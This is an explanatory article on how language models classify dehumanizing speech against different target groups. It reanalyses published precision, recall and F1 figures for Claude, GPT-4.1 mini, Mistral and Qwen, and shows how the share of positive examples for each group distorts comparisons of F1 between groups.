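# How well language models detect dehumanizing speech against different social groups

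## What dehumanizing speech is and how a classifier is scored

Dehumanizing speech is language that describes or treats people as less than fully human, for example as vermin, disease or objects. Because there are far more posts than people can read, researchers and social media companies use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to detect dehumanizing speech and hate speech more broadly. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, used one such model to label 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X for six kinds of hostile rhetoric, including dehumanization. Models make errors, and they tend to make more about some social groups than others. Few studies have measured those differences for dehumanizing speech itself. Most of the evidence concerns hate speech in general, meaning abuse aimed at people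 for their ethnic origin, religion, gender, sexual orientation or a similar characteristic.

### Two ways of denying humanity

Much of the computational work borrows its definition from psychology, particularly from Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006). Haslam thought that earlier writers had mostly failed to say what "humanness" is before describing how people deny it. He separates two senses of the word. Uniquely human characteristics, such as civility, refinement, moral sensibility and higher reasoning, distinguish people from animals. Human nature characteristics, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own, are central to being human whether or not animals share them. Haslam compares these to wings, which are central to being a bird but don't reliably distinguish birds from other creatures. When Haslam and co-workers asked people to rate personality traits on both scales,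 the two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

Dehumanization takes a different form for each sense. Animalistic dehumanization likens people to animals or denies them civility and reason. It usually stems from disgust or contempt, and Haslam's typical examples are ethnic conflicts, including the genocides whose ideologues likened their victims to vermin. Mechanistic dehumanization likens people to objects or machines, or denies them warmth and agency, and is associated more with indifference than with disgust.

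Neither animalistic nor mechanistic dehumanization needs an open insult. Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Explicit*, divide both into explicit and implicit versions. Calling a group cockroaches is explicitly animalistic, while calling its members childish in their decisions is implicitly so. Calling people robots is explicitly mechanistic, while describing them as cold and rigid is implicitly so. Some prompts ask a model to make a similar distinction between "blatant" and "subtle" dehumanization. Assenmacher and colleagues also point out that a comparison with an animal or a machine can be praise, as in "strong like a lion", and that neither psychology nor computer science has an agreed definition of dehumanization. Existing datasets lean heavily towards explicit animal comparisons, so a good score on them mostly shows that a model can detect comparisons of that kind.

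People can also dehumanize others without disliking them. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people dehumanized targets they liked, such as sexualized women. These findings fit poorly with the usual practice in computer science of classifying dehumanizing speech as a type of hate speech. A hate speech detector's performance on a group is therefore only a rough guide to how it would handle subtle dehumanization of that group.

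### Insults, hints and threats

The classification most relevant here comes from Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Learning from the Worst* sorts hateful texts into five types. Derogation openly attacks or insults a group, as in a post complaining that its members sound silly when they talk. Animosity is abuse by implication, such as a suggestion to go somewhere else because there are a lot of members of the group around. Threatening language expresses, supports or encourages an intention to do harm, such as a promise to beat up the next member of the group the writer meets. Dehumanization "perceives or treats people as less than human", as when the victim of a theft calls the thief a rat and mentions his ethnicity. Support for hateful entities glorifies hateful people, events or organizations.

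A post can insult, threaten and dehumanize in a single line, and researchers separate these categories differently. Gerard and colleagues give the claim that immigrants in Springfield were eating dogs and cats as an example of dehumanization, and the claim that a country was sending criminals and drug dealers as an example of negative evaluation. Neither claim compares anyone to an animal, and someone using the definitions of Vidgen and colleagues could reasonably label both as derogation. Human labellers also disagree over such cases, which limits how precisely anyone can score a model against their labels.

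In an earlier study, *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) looked for four signals from social psychology in word choice: strongly negative evaluation of a group, denial of its agency (the capacity to feel, act or think), moral disgust, and vermin metaphors. They used word lists and word statistics to measure these signals in thirty years of *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people.

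### How a prompt turns a language model into a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes. Researchers can turn a general-purpose language model into one by writing instructions (the prompt), adding the text, and restricting the answer to a few fixed options. In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) used three prompts. In the zero-shot prompt, which contains only instructions, they told the model to act as an expert in psychology, list the groups the text targets, and answer "true" or "false" on whether the author dehumanizes each one. In the few-shot prompt, they first gave five examples of dehumanizing text, then asked for "None", "Subtle" or "Blatant" for every group. The third prompt was a variant of the few-shot prompt in which they also asked for a short explanation.

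Saffari and colleagues then combined the answers into a single verdict for each text, counting it as dehumanizing if at least one of the groups in it met the criterion. They scored the same model output twice, once counting only "Blatant" as a yes and once counting "Subtle" as well, so the two scores differ only because of the counting rule.

Adding a few examples to the prompt usually helps. In tests by Assenmacher and colleagues, it improved performance by 12% on average over instructions alone. Models that they fine-tuned, by adjusting the internal weights on labelled data, did better still.

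According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), platforms are similarly moving to language models as Perspective API, a widely used older scoring service, goes out of use, and they now often put their policy in the prompt as ordinary text. Some moderation models return a probability instead of a word. For one of these, Google's ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang set the cut-off at 0.5. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but also flags more harmless posts, so a model's error rates depend on the cut-off its operator chooses.

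### A hundred texts about one group

Suppose a test set holds 100 texts about one group. Human labellers have judged 40 of them dehumanizing and 60 not, and a classifier flags 50. Setting its verdicts against the human labels gives what statisticians call a confusion table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanizing | 30 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 40 |
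| Not dehumanizing | 20 false positives (FP) | 40 true negatives (TN) | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

All the usual scores come from these four numbers.

| Score | Question it answers | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of the dehumanizing texts does the classifier flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 30 / 40 = 0.75 |
| Miss rate | What share of them does it fail to flag? | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − recall | 10 / 40 = 0.25 |
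| False positive rate | What share of the other texts does it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 20 / 60 = 0.33 |
| Precision | What share of the flagged texts are dehumanizing? | TP / (TP + FP) | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |
| F1 | How good are precision and recall together? | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 60 / 90 = 0.67 |

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with a lack of precision because both depend on the same 20 false alarms. The false positive rate divides them by the 60 harmless texts, while precision is calculated from the 50 flagged texts, 40% of which were false alarms.

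Precision and recall often diverge. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of hate speech in general, Qwen3-14B has the highest precision of any model tested on all ten target groups, while gemma-3-27b-it has the highest F1 on nine of them. Qwen3-14B flags fewer texts and is more often right about those it flags.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the lower value than an ordinary average. A classifier that flagged all 100 texts in the example would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.40, giving an ordinary average of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.57. An F1 can therefore look respectable even when the classifier can't distinguish dehumanizing texts from others, and this happens with real models. Gerard and colleagues tested five models on 600 human-checked items, 262 of them positive, before choosing one for their 2.86 million posts. The smallest,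 Gemma-3-1B, had a recall of 0.976, a precision of 0.439 and an F1 of 0.600, while flagging every item would have given an F1 of about 0.61. The model's Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 0 when there is none, was 0.011. The model they chose, Qwen3-14B, had an F1 of 0.798 and a kappa of 0.588.

An F1 score is hard to interpret without the positive share, the fraction of test items that are dehumanizing (0.40 in the example), because F1 changes with it even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same. F1 also depends on which class it is computed for, since the formula leaves out true negatives. The same classifier's F1 for the harmless class is 0.73, and some studies report the average of the two scores, called macro-F1.

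### A separate score for each target group

To score a classifier on each target group, researchers sort the test texts by the group they are about and make a confusion table for each group. This is called disaggregated evaluation. They do this because a pooled score gives most weight to the groups with the most texts.

Suppose a test set has 900 texts about group A and 100 about group B, and 40% of each are dehumanizing. If a classifier catches 324 of the 360 dehumanizing texts about A and 20 of the 40 about B, its pooled recall is 344 out of 400, or 0.86, even though its recall for B is only 0.50. Real test sets can be about this lopsided. In one of the two that Saffari and colleagues used, 385 of the 1,812 texts are about Black people and 45 are about South Asians. Recall for small groups is also sensitive to single errors, since with 40 dehumanizing texts, one more miss lowers it by 2.5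 percentage points.

A classifier's overall score can hide failures on particular groups, though the measured cases come from hate speech in general. In *PersonaHate* (2026), Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 3 had an overall F1 of 85.5% but only 63.5% on texts about straight people, its weakest subgroup. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), all four models scored above 0.95 on a standard test suite in balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless texts left unflagged. Yet changing only the name of the group reversed one model's verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates.

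Some researchers summarize the gaps between groups in one number. In *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024) average the absolute differences between each group's miss rate and the overall miss rate, and do the same for false positive rates. In the example, the overall miss rate is 0.14, and the rates for A and B are 0.10 and 0.50, so the differences are 0.04 and 0.36 and their average is 0.20. A classifier with the same miss rate for every group would score 0. The average makes classifiers easy to compare but doesn't show which group has the higher error rate.

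A gap between groups' scores is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to judge the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor will generally score differently on groups whose data differ, for instance in their positive share. Equal scores don't rule out bias either, because if the data selection or the labels are biased, a model can match the labels equally well for every group and reproduce the bias. One common standard of fairness requires equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups, and another requires equal precision. An imperfect classifier generally can't meet both when positive shares differ.

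### The people attacked and the people who post

Moderation can be unfair to a group as the target of posts or as their source. Chen and colleagues note that research on bias in hate speech detection has dealt mainly with the people who write posts, and they study target groups instead. When a classifier has a high miss rate for a target group, many attacks on its members stay online. A high false positive rate means that harmless posts disappear because they mention the group, and the immediate loss falls on the people who wrote them.

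Writers often belong to the group they are writing about. They discuss their own religion or sexuality, quote abuse they have received, and use reclaimed slurs, which are words a community has taken over from its abusers as a sign of solidarity. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, with labels from members of the communities concerned. None of the systems agreed reliably with those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. A stricter setting that caught more attacks on Black people could easily remove more posts by Black authors. Survey research reviewed in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that Black and trans users were more likely than others to lose posts or accounts over discussions of identity or justice.

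Other harms to authors are unrelated to the post's topic. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites the misclassification of African-American English, where the dialect itself triggers the classifier. A table sorted by target group would not show these errors, since the posts may not mention any group.

Sorting the posts by author instead creates a different problem. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on fairness in working commercial systems, points out that the false positive rate includes every harmless post in its denominator, even "Happy birthday!". A group that posts a lot of small talk will therefore have a low rate even if the classifier handles its arguments about politics or religion badly.

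Many test sets cannot show how a classifier treats different groups of authors. In the dataset from Vidgen and colleagues, annotators wrote the texts themselves, sometimes after looking at real hate sites, and recorded whom each hateful text attacks. The texts have no original posters whose group could be looked up, so results on that dataset describe only the treatment of target groups.

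## Four language models tested on ten target groups

Saffari and colleagues published the final version of their study in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large language-processing conference. It provides the most direct evidence so far on how the detection of dehumanizing speech varies with the target group. They ran four language models on the same texts and charted each model's F1 score for the ten most frequently targeted groups. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about equally well for most of them. GPT-4.1 mini, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored much lower for women, Muslims and trans people than for the other groups. However, these three models could hardly tell dehumanizing speech from other hate speech, so their group scores are less reliable than Claude's.

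### Texts written to fool a classifier

All the texts come from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset of 41,255 English entries. Twenty trained annotators wrote the entries in four rounds between September 2020 and January 2021. An annotator typed a text into a web page, immediately saw how a classifier judged it, and tried to get the classifier to mislabel it. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 125 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). After each round, the researchers retrained it on the new entries, which made it harder to fool. From the second round on, half of the entries were existing ones changed just enough to reverse the correct label, for instance by replacing "black people" with "the local council".

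The annotators recorded the type of hate from the second round on. They marked 906 entries as dehumanization, about 6% of the hateful entries with a recorded type. The classifiers misclassified 24.8% of the dehumanizing entries, compared with 46.4% for animosity and 55.4% for support for hateful entities. Vidgen and colleagues note that the classifiers generally made the fewest errors on overt kinds of hate, so the dehumanizing entries in this dataset, like those in others, probably lean towards explicit comparisons.

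The annotators did not count attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals as hate because such attacks were out of scope. The dataset therefore can't show how well a model detects the dehumanization of these groups. It also contains texts that are "not hateful" under its own rules but that a reader could fairly call dehumanizing. Examples would be a sentence comparing men to pigs, or an old insult about vermin rewritten to target the local council.

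Because only a small number of people wrote the texts, some of the apparent differences between target groups could be differences between the writers. In the fourth round, each annotator concentrated on one assigned identity, such as Muslims or women, and looked through hostile forums for inspiration. Vidgen and colleagues found that a classifier performed substantially worse on texts by annotators whose work was not in its training data, which suggests that the writers had recognizable habits. The whole dataset also covers the groups unevenly, with 2,278 entries attacking Black people and 2,192 attacking women, but 533 attacking refugees and 410 attacking Arabs.

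### Two test sets and five ways of scoring

Saffari and colleagues built two test sets from this material, each with 1,812 texts. Both contain the 906 dehumanizing entries. The other 906 texts are neutral or unrelated in the general set, and hateful entries of the remaining types (derogation, animosity, threats and support for hateful entities) in the hate-only set. Half the texts in each set are therefore dehumanizing, a far higher share than a moderator would meet on a real platform.

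Each model was tested with the zero-shot prompt, the few-shot prompt and the variant in which it also had to give an explanation. The last two prompts were each scored twice, once with "Subtle" answers counted and once without, which makes five configurations per model. Because one dehumanized group was enough for a positive verdict, a model could be credited with a correct detection on a text about refugees even if it had decided that the text dehumanized a different group.

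The four models differed widely in size and standing. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the strongest commercial models of early 2025. GPT-4.1 mini was a smaller, cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, and Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are open models with about seven billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. Any advantage for Claude could come from its size as much as from how Anthropic trained it.

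### Overall scores, and what lies behind them

Claude's best F1 on the general set was 85.8%, using the explanation prompt and counting only "Blatant". Mistral and Qwen each reached about 73%, and GPT-4.1 mini 60%. On the hate-only set, Claude's best was 81.0%, using the few-shot prompt and again counting only "Blatant". The other three scored between 64% and 69%.

Those last figures sound mediocre but usable until one works out what they consist of. Saffari and colleagues publish accuracy and F1, and because exactly half of the texts are dehumanizing, these two numbers are enough to recover the full confusion table:

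errors = (1 − accuracy) × 1,812

true positives = errors × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

Claude's accuracy of 78.42% means it made 391 errors. Applying the second formula to its F1 of 80.99% gives 833 true positives, so Claude missed 73 of the 906 dehumanizing texts, and the other 318 errors were false alarms. The same calculation works for the other models. The table below shows each model in the configuration with its highest F1 on the hate-only set. The last row is a hypothetical classifier that flags every text.

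| Model and configuration | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Rightly not flagged | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, few-shot, "Blatant" only | 833 | 73 | 318 | 588 | 91.9% | 35.1% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, few-shot, "Subtle" included | 860 | 46 | 743 | 163 | 94.9% | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 809 | 97 | 667 | 239 | 89.3% | 73.6% | 67.9% |
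| GPT-4.1 mini, few-shot, "Subtle" included | 802 | 104 | 797 | 109 | 88.5% | 88.0% | 64.0% |
| Flag everything | 906 | 0 | 906 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

Saffari and colleagues list false alarms by type of hate. These add up to 318 for Claude and 667 for Mistral, which matches the reconstruction.

Qwen and Mistral beat the hypothetical classifier by a point or two, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse than it. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 88.5% of the dehumanizing texts and 88.0% of the other hateful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Claude did much better, but 28% of the texts it flagged were some other kind of hate.

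All four models did better than the weakest word-based method in the study. Saffari and colleagues also tested the four signals that Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky proposed in 2020. Flagging a text only when all four were present caught three of the 906 dehumanizing texts. Using vermin metaphors alone worked better, with an accuracy of 55.1% on the hate-only set, higher than GPT-4.1 mini's in any configuration.

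### The cost of counting "subtle" cases

Claude led only when the prompt allowed it to answer "Subtle" and the researchers counted that answer as a no. With the zero-shot prompt, it flagged 799 of the 906 texts containing other kinds of hate as dehumanizing, and its F1 was 67.8%, slightly below Mistral's.

In the few-shot results, when "Subtle" counted as dehumanization, Claude caught 890 dehumanizing texts instead of 833, but its false alarms rose from 318 to 820. Claude judged 559 texts subtly but not blatantly dehumanizing, and the annotators had labelled only 57 of them as dehumanization. Each entry has only one type, so the annotators may have filed some real but implicit dehumanization under derogation or animosity. The scores can't show whether Claude was picking up these cases or using "Subtle" for texts that were hateful without being dehumanizing.

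Counting "Subtle" answers as dehumanization barely affected Qwen's F1 but greatly changed its errors. With the few-shot prompt, F1 was 68.6% when "Subtle" counted and 68.3% when only "Blatant" did. Excluding "Subtle" cut false alarms from 743 to 282, raised misses from 46 to 290, and raised accuracy from 56.5% to 68.4%. Choosing by F1 would therefore favor the version that flags most hate speech as dehumanization. The researchers seem to have chosen this way, since Mistral's 667 false alarms come from the configuration with its highest F1, not the one with its highest accuracy. They also chose each model's best configuration on the same texts they used to score it, which somewhat inflates every model's results.

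The two test sets contain the same dehumanizing texts, and Claude's results on them differed only in false alarms. With the few-shot prompt and only "Blatant" counting, Claude caught 834 dehumanizing texts in the general set and 833 in the hate-only set, but it raised 230 false alarms in the general set and 318 in the hate-only set. It is surprising that a strong model called a quarter of "neutral or unrelated" texts blatantly dehumanizing, but the way annotators wrote the non-hateful entries may explain it. Many were meant to look hateful, and they included personal abuse, swearing and replies that quote hate to condemn it.

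### Five different examples

Few-shot results depend on the examples in the prompt. When Saffari and colleagues changed only the five examples in Claude's prompt, its accuracy on the hate-only set fell from 78.4% to 71.5%, so it disagreed with the annotators on 126 more texts. These figures cover the whole set, but a shift of this size could easily reorder target groups with similar scores.

The 2024 version of the study tried something similar with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It used two sets of five examples, hand-picked from 42 texts that dehumanize Muslims, with one set judged closer to dehumanization and the other closer to hate speech in general. On the hate-only data, the two sets gave almost the same accuracy, 69.5% and 68.8%, and the study concluded that the choice between them made no great difference. On a much smaller group of texts about Muslims, the accuracies were 72.3%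 and 78.3%, a difference of about five texts.

The examples show how hard it is to separate dehumanization from general hate speech. The set meant to be closer to general hate speech includes a text that calls Muslims "subhumanish" and another that describes Britain as "swarming" with them. The set meant to be closer to dehumanization includes a remark that Muslim countries are full of terrorists, which does not compare anyone to an animal or a thing. All ten examples concern Muslims, so a model given five of them may do better on texts about Muslims than on texts about disabled people, although the 2024 version did not test this.

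### Results for each target group

Saffari and colleagues compared the groups using the hate-only set and each model's best configuration. They published the F1 scores as a chart without the numbers, so the size of the gaps is known only roughly. They looked more closely at the misses and false alarms of Claude and Mistral, which they considered the two best models.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral-7B |
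|---|---|---|
| Groups with lower F1 | Women and trans people, slightly | Women, Muslims and trans people, markedly |
| Groups with more misses | Lesbians, immigrants | Refugees, South Asians |
| Groups with more false alarms | Some of Mistral's groups, at lower levels | Gay men, Chinese people, trans people |

Qwen and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly on the same three groups as Mistral. All three models flagged most texts as dehumanizing, and when a classifier does that, a group's F1 depends heavily on how many of that group's texts actually are dehumanizing. The models' scores may therefore follow a similar pattern because they were tested on the same texts, rather than because they share a bias.

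Saffari and colleagues report errors as a share of all the texts about a group, dehumanizing or not. "Recognition blindness" is the share that are dehumanizing texts the model missed, and "over-sensitivity" is the share that are false alarms. Unlike the ordinary miss rate and false positive rate, these figures depend on how many of the texts are dehumanizing. If 40 of 100 texts about a group are dehumanizing and a model misses 10 of them, its miss rate is 25% and its recognition blindness is 10%. If 80 of the 100 were dehumanizing and the model still missed a quarter of them, the miss rate would stay at 25%, but recognition blindness would double to 20%.

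On this measure, false alarms outnumber misses for most groups. Across the whole hate-only set, Claude's false alarms make up 17.5% of all texts and its misses 4.0%, compared with 36.8% and 5.4% for Mistral. The researchers report that the errors are statistically significant, but the lists of missed groups are based on few texts, because Claude missed 73 and Mistral 97, spread over many groups.

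Mistral's F1 was low for both women and Muslims, but Saffari and colleagues do not single out either group for misses or false alarms. For trans people, the low F1 is consistent with the many false alarms, which lower precision and therefore F1.

Every text in the hate-only set is hateful, so when Mistral is over-sensitive about gay men, it is mislabeling insults or threats against them as dehumanizing. The result does not show that it flags harmless posts about them. These false alarms would make no difference to a platform that removes all hate speech, but they would matter to one that penalizes dehumanization more heavily. They would also matter to a researcher counting how often each group is dehumanized, who would overestimate the figure for gay men.

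### What the models took for dehumanization

For both Claude and Mistral, most false alarms were derogation, followed by animosity and then threats. This order may only reflect how common each type is in the source dataset, where derogation makes up about 70% of the hateful entries other than dehumanization, animosity 24% and threats 4%. If the researchers drew their 906 comparison texts in roughly those proportions, a model that raised false alarms at random would produce the same ranking.

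Saffari and colleagues got better evidence from another experiment on the same texts, in which they asked Claude and GPT-4.1 mini to choose among all five types of hate after seeing one example of each. When either model got a dehumanizing text wrong, it most often called it derogation. GPT-4.1 mini mislabeled about a third of all the dehumanizing texts this way. Claude distinguished threats and support for hateful entities fairly well from the other types, and its remaining errors mainly involved derogation. Human readers would also expect dehumanization and derogation to be hard to separate, since calling someone a rat both dehumanizes and insults them.

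One of the published mistakes involves a text complaining that a person who earned over $75,000 in 2018 and may now be struggling gets nothing, while "illegals" and refugees get $350 million. The annotators labelled it animosity. Claude called it dehumanizing with the zero-shot prompt, blatantly dehumanizing with the few-shot prompt, and subtly dehumanizing when it also had to explain its answer. The text is hostile, and "illegals" is a stigmatizing word, but nothing in it likens anyone to an animal or an object. Saffari and colleagues found that the models tended to treat a harsh tone as dehumanization, including in texts with strong language or threats of violence.

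The other mistake involves a joke in the form of a quiz, which asks whether a dog or a member of a certain group is smarter and answers that it is obviously the dog. The joke was missed with both the zero-shot and few-shot prompts, but was detected with the prompt that asked for an explanation. The comparison with an animal is plain to a human reader, but the joke implies it through its structure and never calls anyone a dog. Asking for explanations didn't help in general, however. Claude's accuracy on the hate-only set was slightly lower with explanations (76.9%) than without them (78.4%).

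### GPT-4 had done better in 2024

The version of the study that Saffari and colleagues posted in February 2024 tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 performed best. On the general set, with the explanation prompt and only "Blatant" counted as dehumanizing, its recall was 91.4% and its precision 74.4%, which works out to an accuracy of about 80%. On the hate-only set, its recall was the same and its precision was 65.5%, for an F1 of 76.3%, below Claude's 81.0% but well above the scores of the three other models of 2025. Subtle cases were already a problem in this version. With the few-shot prompt, counting them as dehumanizing raised GPT-4's recall on the hate-only set from 91.1% to 97.6% but lowered its precision from 63.6% to 53.3%.

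GPT-4.1 mini came out about a year after those tests, and its best accuracy on the general set was 50.3%, no better than chance. It is smaller than GPT-4, but a drop from 80% to chance is hard to explain by size, especially since the much older Mistral-7B reached 67.4% on the same texts.

In the experiment with five types of hate, GPT-4.1 mini picked the correct type for 55.5% of the texts, so it must have been right at least that often about whether the type was dehumanization. Yet when it was asked only that simpler question, its accuracy was about 50%. It could therefore distinguish the texts somewhat better than the main result suggests, and the fault may lie in the prompt or in how the researchers' software read the answers. In 2024, for example, Llama 2 sometimes replied with general remarks about the sensitivity of the subject, in a form that the software could not process. GPT-4.1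 mini's scores for individual groups are best disregarded until someone repeats the test.

Prompt wording may have caused errors too. With the zero-shot prompt in the 2024 version, the model has to decide whether "the author" dehumanizes each group. With the few-shot prompt, it has to decide whether the group is "subjected to" any form of dehumanization, which can be true even if the author objects to it. In one post, the writer protests that a man who admitted killing a pregnant Muslim woman had gone free. GPT-3.5 labeled the post blatantly dehumanizing towards Muslims, on the grounds that the acquittal implied their lives were not valued. That is a defensible description of the events, but the label is wrong because the writer is defending Muslims. GPT-4 made a related mistake with a text whose writer complains about the treatment of Black people and uses a racial slur for a group that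 includes the writer. It labeled the slur blatant dehumanization without taking into account who was using it. A moderator relying on such answers would remove complaints about dehumanization along with dehumanizing posts.

### Models that have since gone out of service

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already being retired when the study appeared. Anthropic announced the retirement on October 28, 2025 and shut the model down on February 19, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Requests to the model on Anthropic's own service now fail, so other researchers can no longer repeat the study's most important result there. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative research as a drawback of retiring them. The newest model on its current list is Claude Fable 5.2, several generations later. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B remain usable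 because anyone can keep a copy, but they were small models even in 2025.

There seems to be no published retest of the same groups on newer models. The closest recent results are for Qwen3-14B, a newer, larger relative of Qwen2.5-7B. Gerard and colleagues chose it for their 2.86 million posts. For dehumanization, it had a recall of 90.9%, a precision of 71.4% and an F1 of 80.0%, close to Claude's result on the hate-only set. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.683 for dehumanization, higher than for any of the other five kinds of rhetoric.

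The two results are not directly comparable, because Gerard and colleagues used real posts and did not compare dehumanizing posts only with other hate speech. Their sample was also small. The published scores are consistent with a test of 100 posts, 33 of them dehumanizing, in which the model correctly flagged 30 of those and wrongly flagged 12 others. That would average about three dehumanizing posts for each of the ten target groups.

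## How the make-up of the test set moves F1

F1 depends on both a model's error rates and the share of test texts that are dehumanizing. If that share differs between groups, a model with identical error rates for every group will still get unequal F1 scores. Saffari and colleagues compared ten groups by F1 without adjusting for this difference. Their counts suggest that the low scores for women, Muslims and trans people could come largely from the make-up of the test set, and that Claude's nearly even scores could hide uneven error rates. The calculations below use figures published by Saffari and colleagues and by Vidgen and colleagues, but the results do not appear in either study.

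### From error rates to F1

Take a set of texts with positive share p, and a classifier with recall r and false positive rate f. As fractions of the whole set, the true positives are pr, the false negatives p(1 − r) and the false positives (1 − p)f. Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives:

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f)

Recall depends only on the dehumanizing texts and the false positive rate only on the others, so neither changes with the proportion of dehumanizing texts in the test set. F1 does change, because precision does. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, illustrate this by removing a random half of the positive examples from a test set. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision falls because the number of true positives is halved while the number of false positives is unchanged.

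A classifier that flags every text has r = 1 and f = 1, so the formula reduces to 2p / (1 + p). On a balanced set, its F1 is 0.67, close to that of the three weaker models on the hate-only set. The next table keeps each model's overall error rates on that set fixed and changes only the positive share.

| | p = 0.30 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (r = 0.92, f = 0.35) | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
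| Mistral-7B (r = 0.89, f = 0.74) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Flag everything (r = 1, f = 1) | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Raising the share of dehumanizing texts from 30% to 75% adds 23 points to Claude's F1 and 34 to Mistral's, although neither model has become any better. At 75%, Mistral scores below a classifier that flags every text. A model beats that classifier on F1 only if its recall r is greater than p + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of dehumanizing texts and f is the model's false positive rate. Mistral falls behind once p passes 59%, and Claude once it passes 88%. When most texts about a group are dehumanizing, even a high F1 is weak evidence that a model can recognize dehumanization.

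*Anomaly Detection*, a 2021 paper on finding rare events in data, also warns about comparing F1 across datasets. In its experiment with an easy and a hard artificial dataset, changing the share of positives was enough to give the hard one the higher F1. The texts about one target group are in effect a small dataset, so a low F1 for a group doesn't show that texts about that group are harder to classify. Macro-F1 has the same weakness because, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out, both class scores it averages depend on the share of positives.

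### The positive share differs by group

Saffari and colleagues list how many texts concern each group in each test set, but not how many of those texts are dehumanizing. Both sets contain the same 906 dehumanizing texts, so the number about any group can't exceed the lower of its two counts. The hate-only set has 187 texts about women and the general set has 99, so at most 99 of the 187 (53%) are dehumanizing. The maximum is 68 of 113 (60%) for Muslims, 48 of 70 (69%) for trans people and 335 of 385 (87%) for Black people.

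The true shares may be much lower than these limits, because the general set also contains other attacks on the same groups. The 2024 version of the study counts 42 texts that dehumanize Muslims, which would be 37% of the 113. In that version, 414 of the 906 texts added to the dehumanizing ones were also hateful. If the final version kept that mix, it would help explain why Claude called a quarter of the added texts blatantly dehumanizing.

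Anyone with the public data file could replace the limits with exact counts. The file's documentation, *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), lists columns for the type of hate and the group attacked. Without those counts, the published totals allow two rough estimates.

The first uses the hate-only set, whose other half consists of 906 texts from the 14,159 entries labeled as derogation, animosity, threats or support for hateful entities. That is 6.4% of them. The dataset contains 2,192 entries attacking women. If d of these are dehumanizing, the hate-only set should contain all d of them and about 6.4% of the rest:

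d + 0.064 × (2,192 − d) = 187

The solution is about 50 texts, or 27% of the 187. The second estimate applies the same reasoning to the general set, assuming it still contains 414 of the dataset's 21,356 other hateful entries. For women, this gives about 58 dehumanizing texts, or 31% of the 187.

| Group | Texts in the hate-only set | Highest possible positive share | First estimate | Second estimate |
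|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 187 | 53% | 27% | 31% |
| Muslims | 113 | 60% | 38% | 41% |
| Trans people | 70 | 69% | 12% | 42% |
| Black people | 385 | 87% | 66% | 77% |

For Muslims, the first method gives about 42 dehumanizing texts, the same as the 2024 count. For trans people, the two methods give very different results. By the first, about 62 of the 70 texts should be other kinds of attack, which leaves about 8 dehumanizing texts. That estimate is unreliable because chance could easily make the 62 higher or lower by 15. Both methods assume that the researchers drew the comparison texts at random and grouped the entries as Vidgen and colleagues did. The groupings may not match exactly, because an entry can name several groups and the dataset has separate labels for Black women and Muslim women.

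Even with those uncertainties, both estimates differ widely between women and Black people. Most of the hate-only texts about Black people are dehumanizing, whereas those about women mostly attack them in other ways, such as insults.

### Equal error rates would produce unequal scores

Suppose that each model had exactly the same recall and false positive rate for every group. The formula then predicts these F1 scores, with the range covering the two estimates of the positive share:

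| Group | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.64–0.68 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Muslims | 0.73–0.76 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Trans people | 0.41–0.77 | 0.24–0.62 |
| Black people | 0.88–0.91 | 0.79–0.85 |

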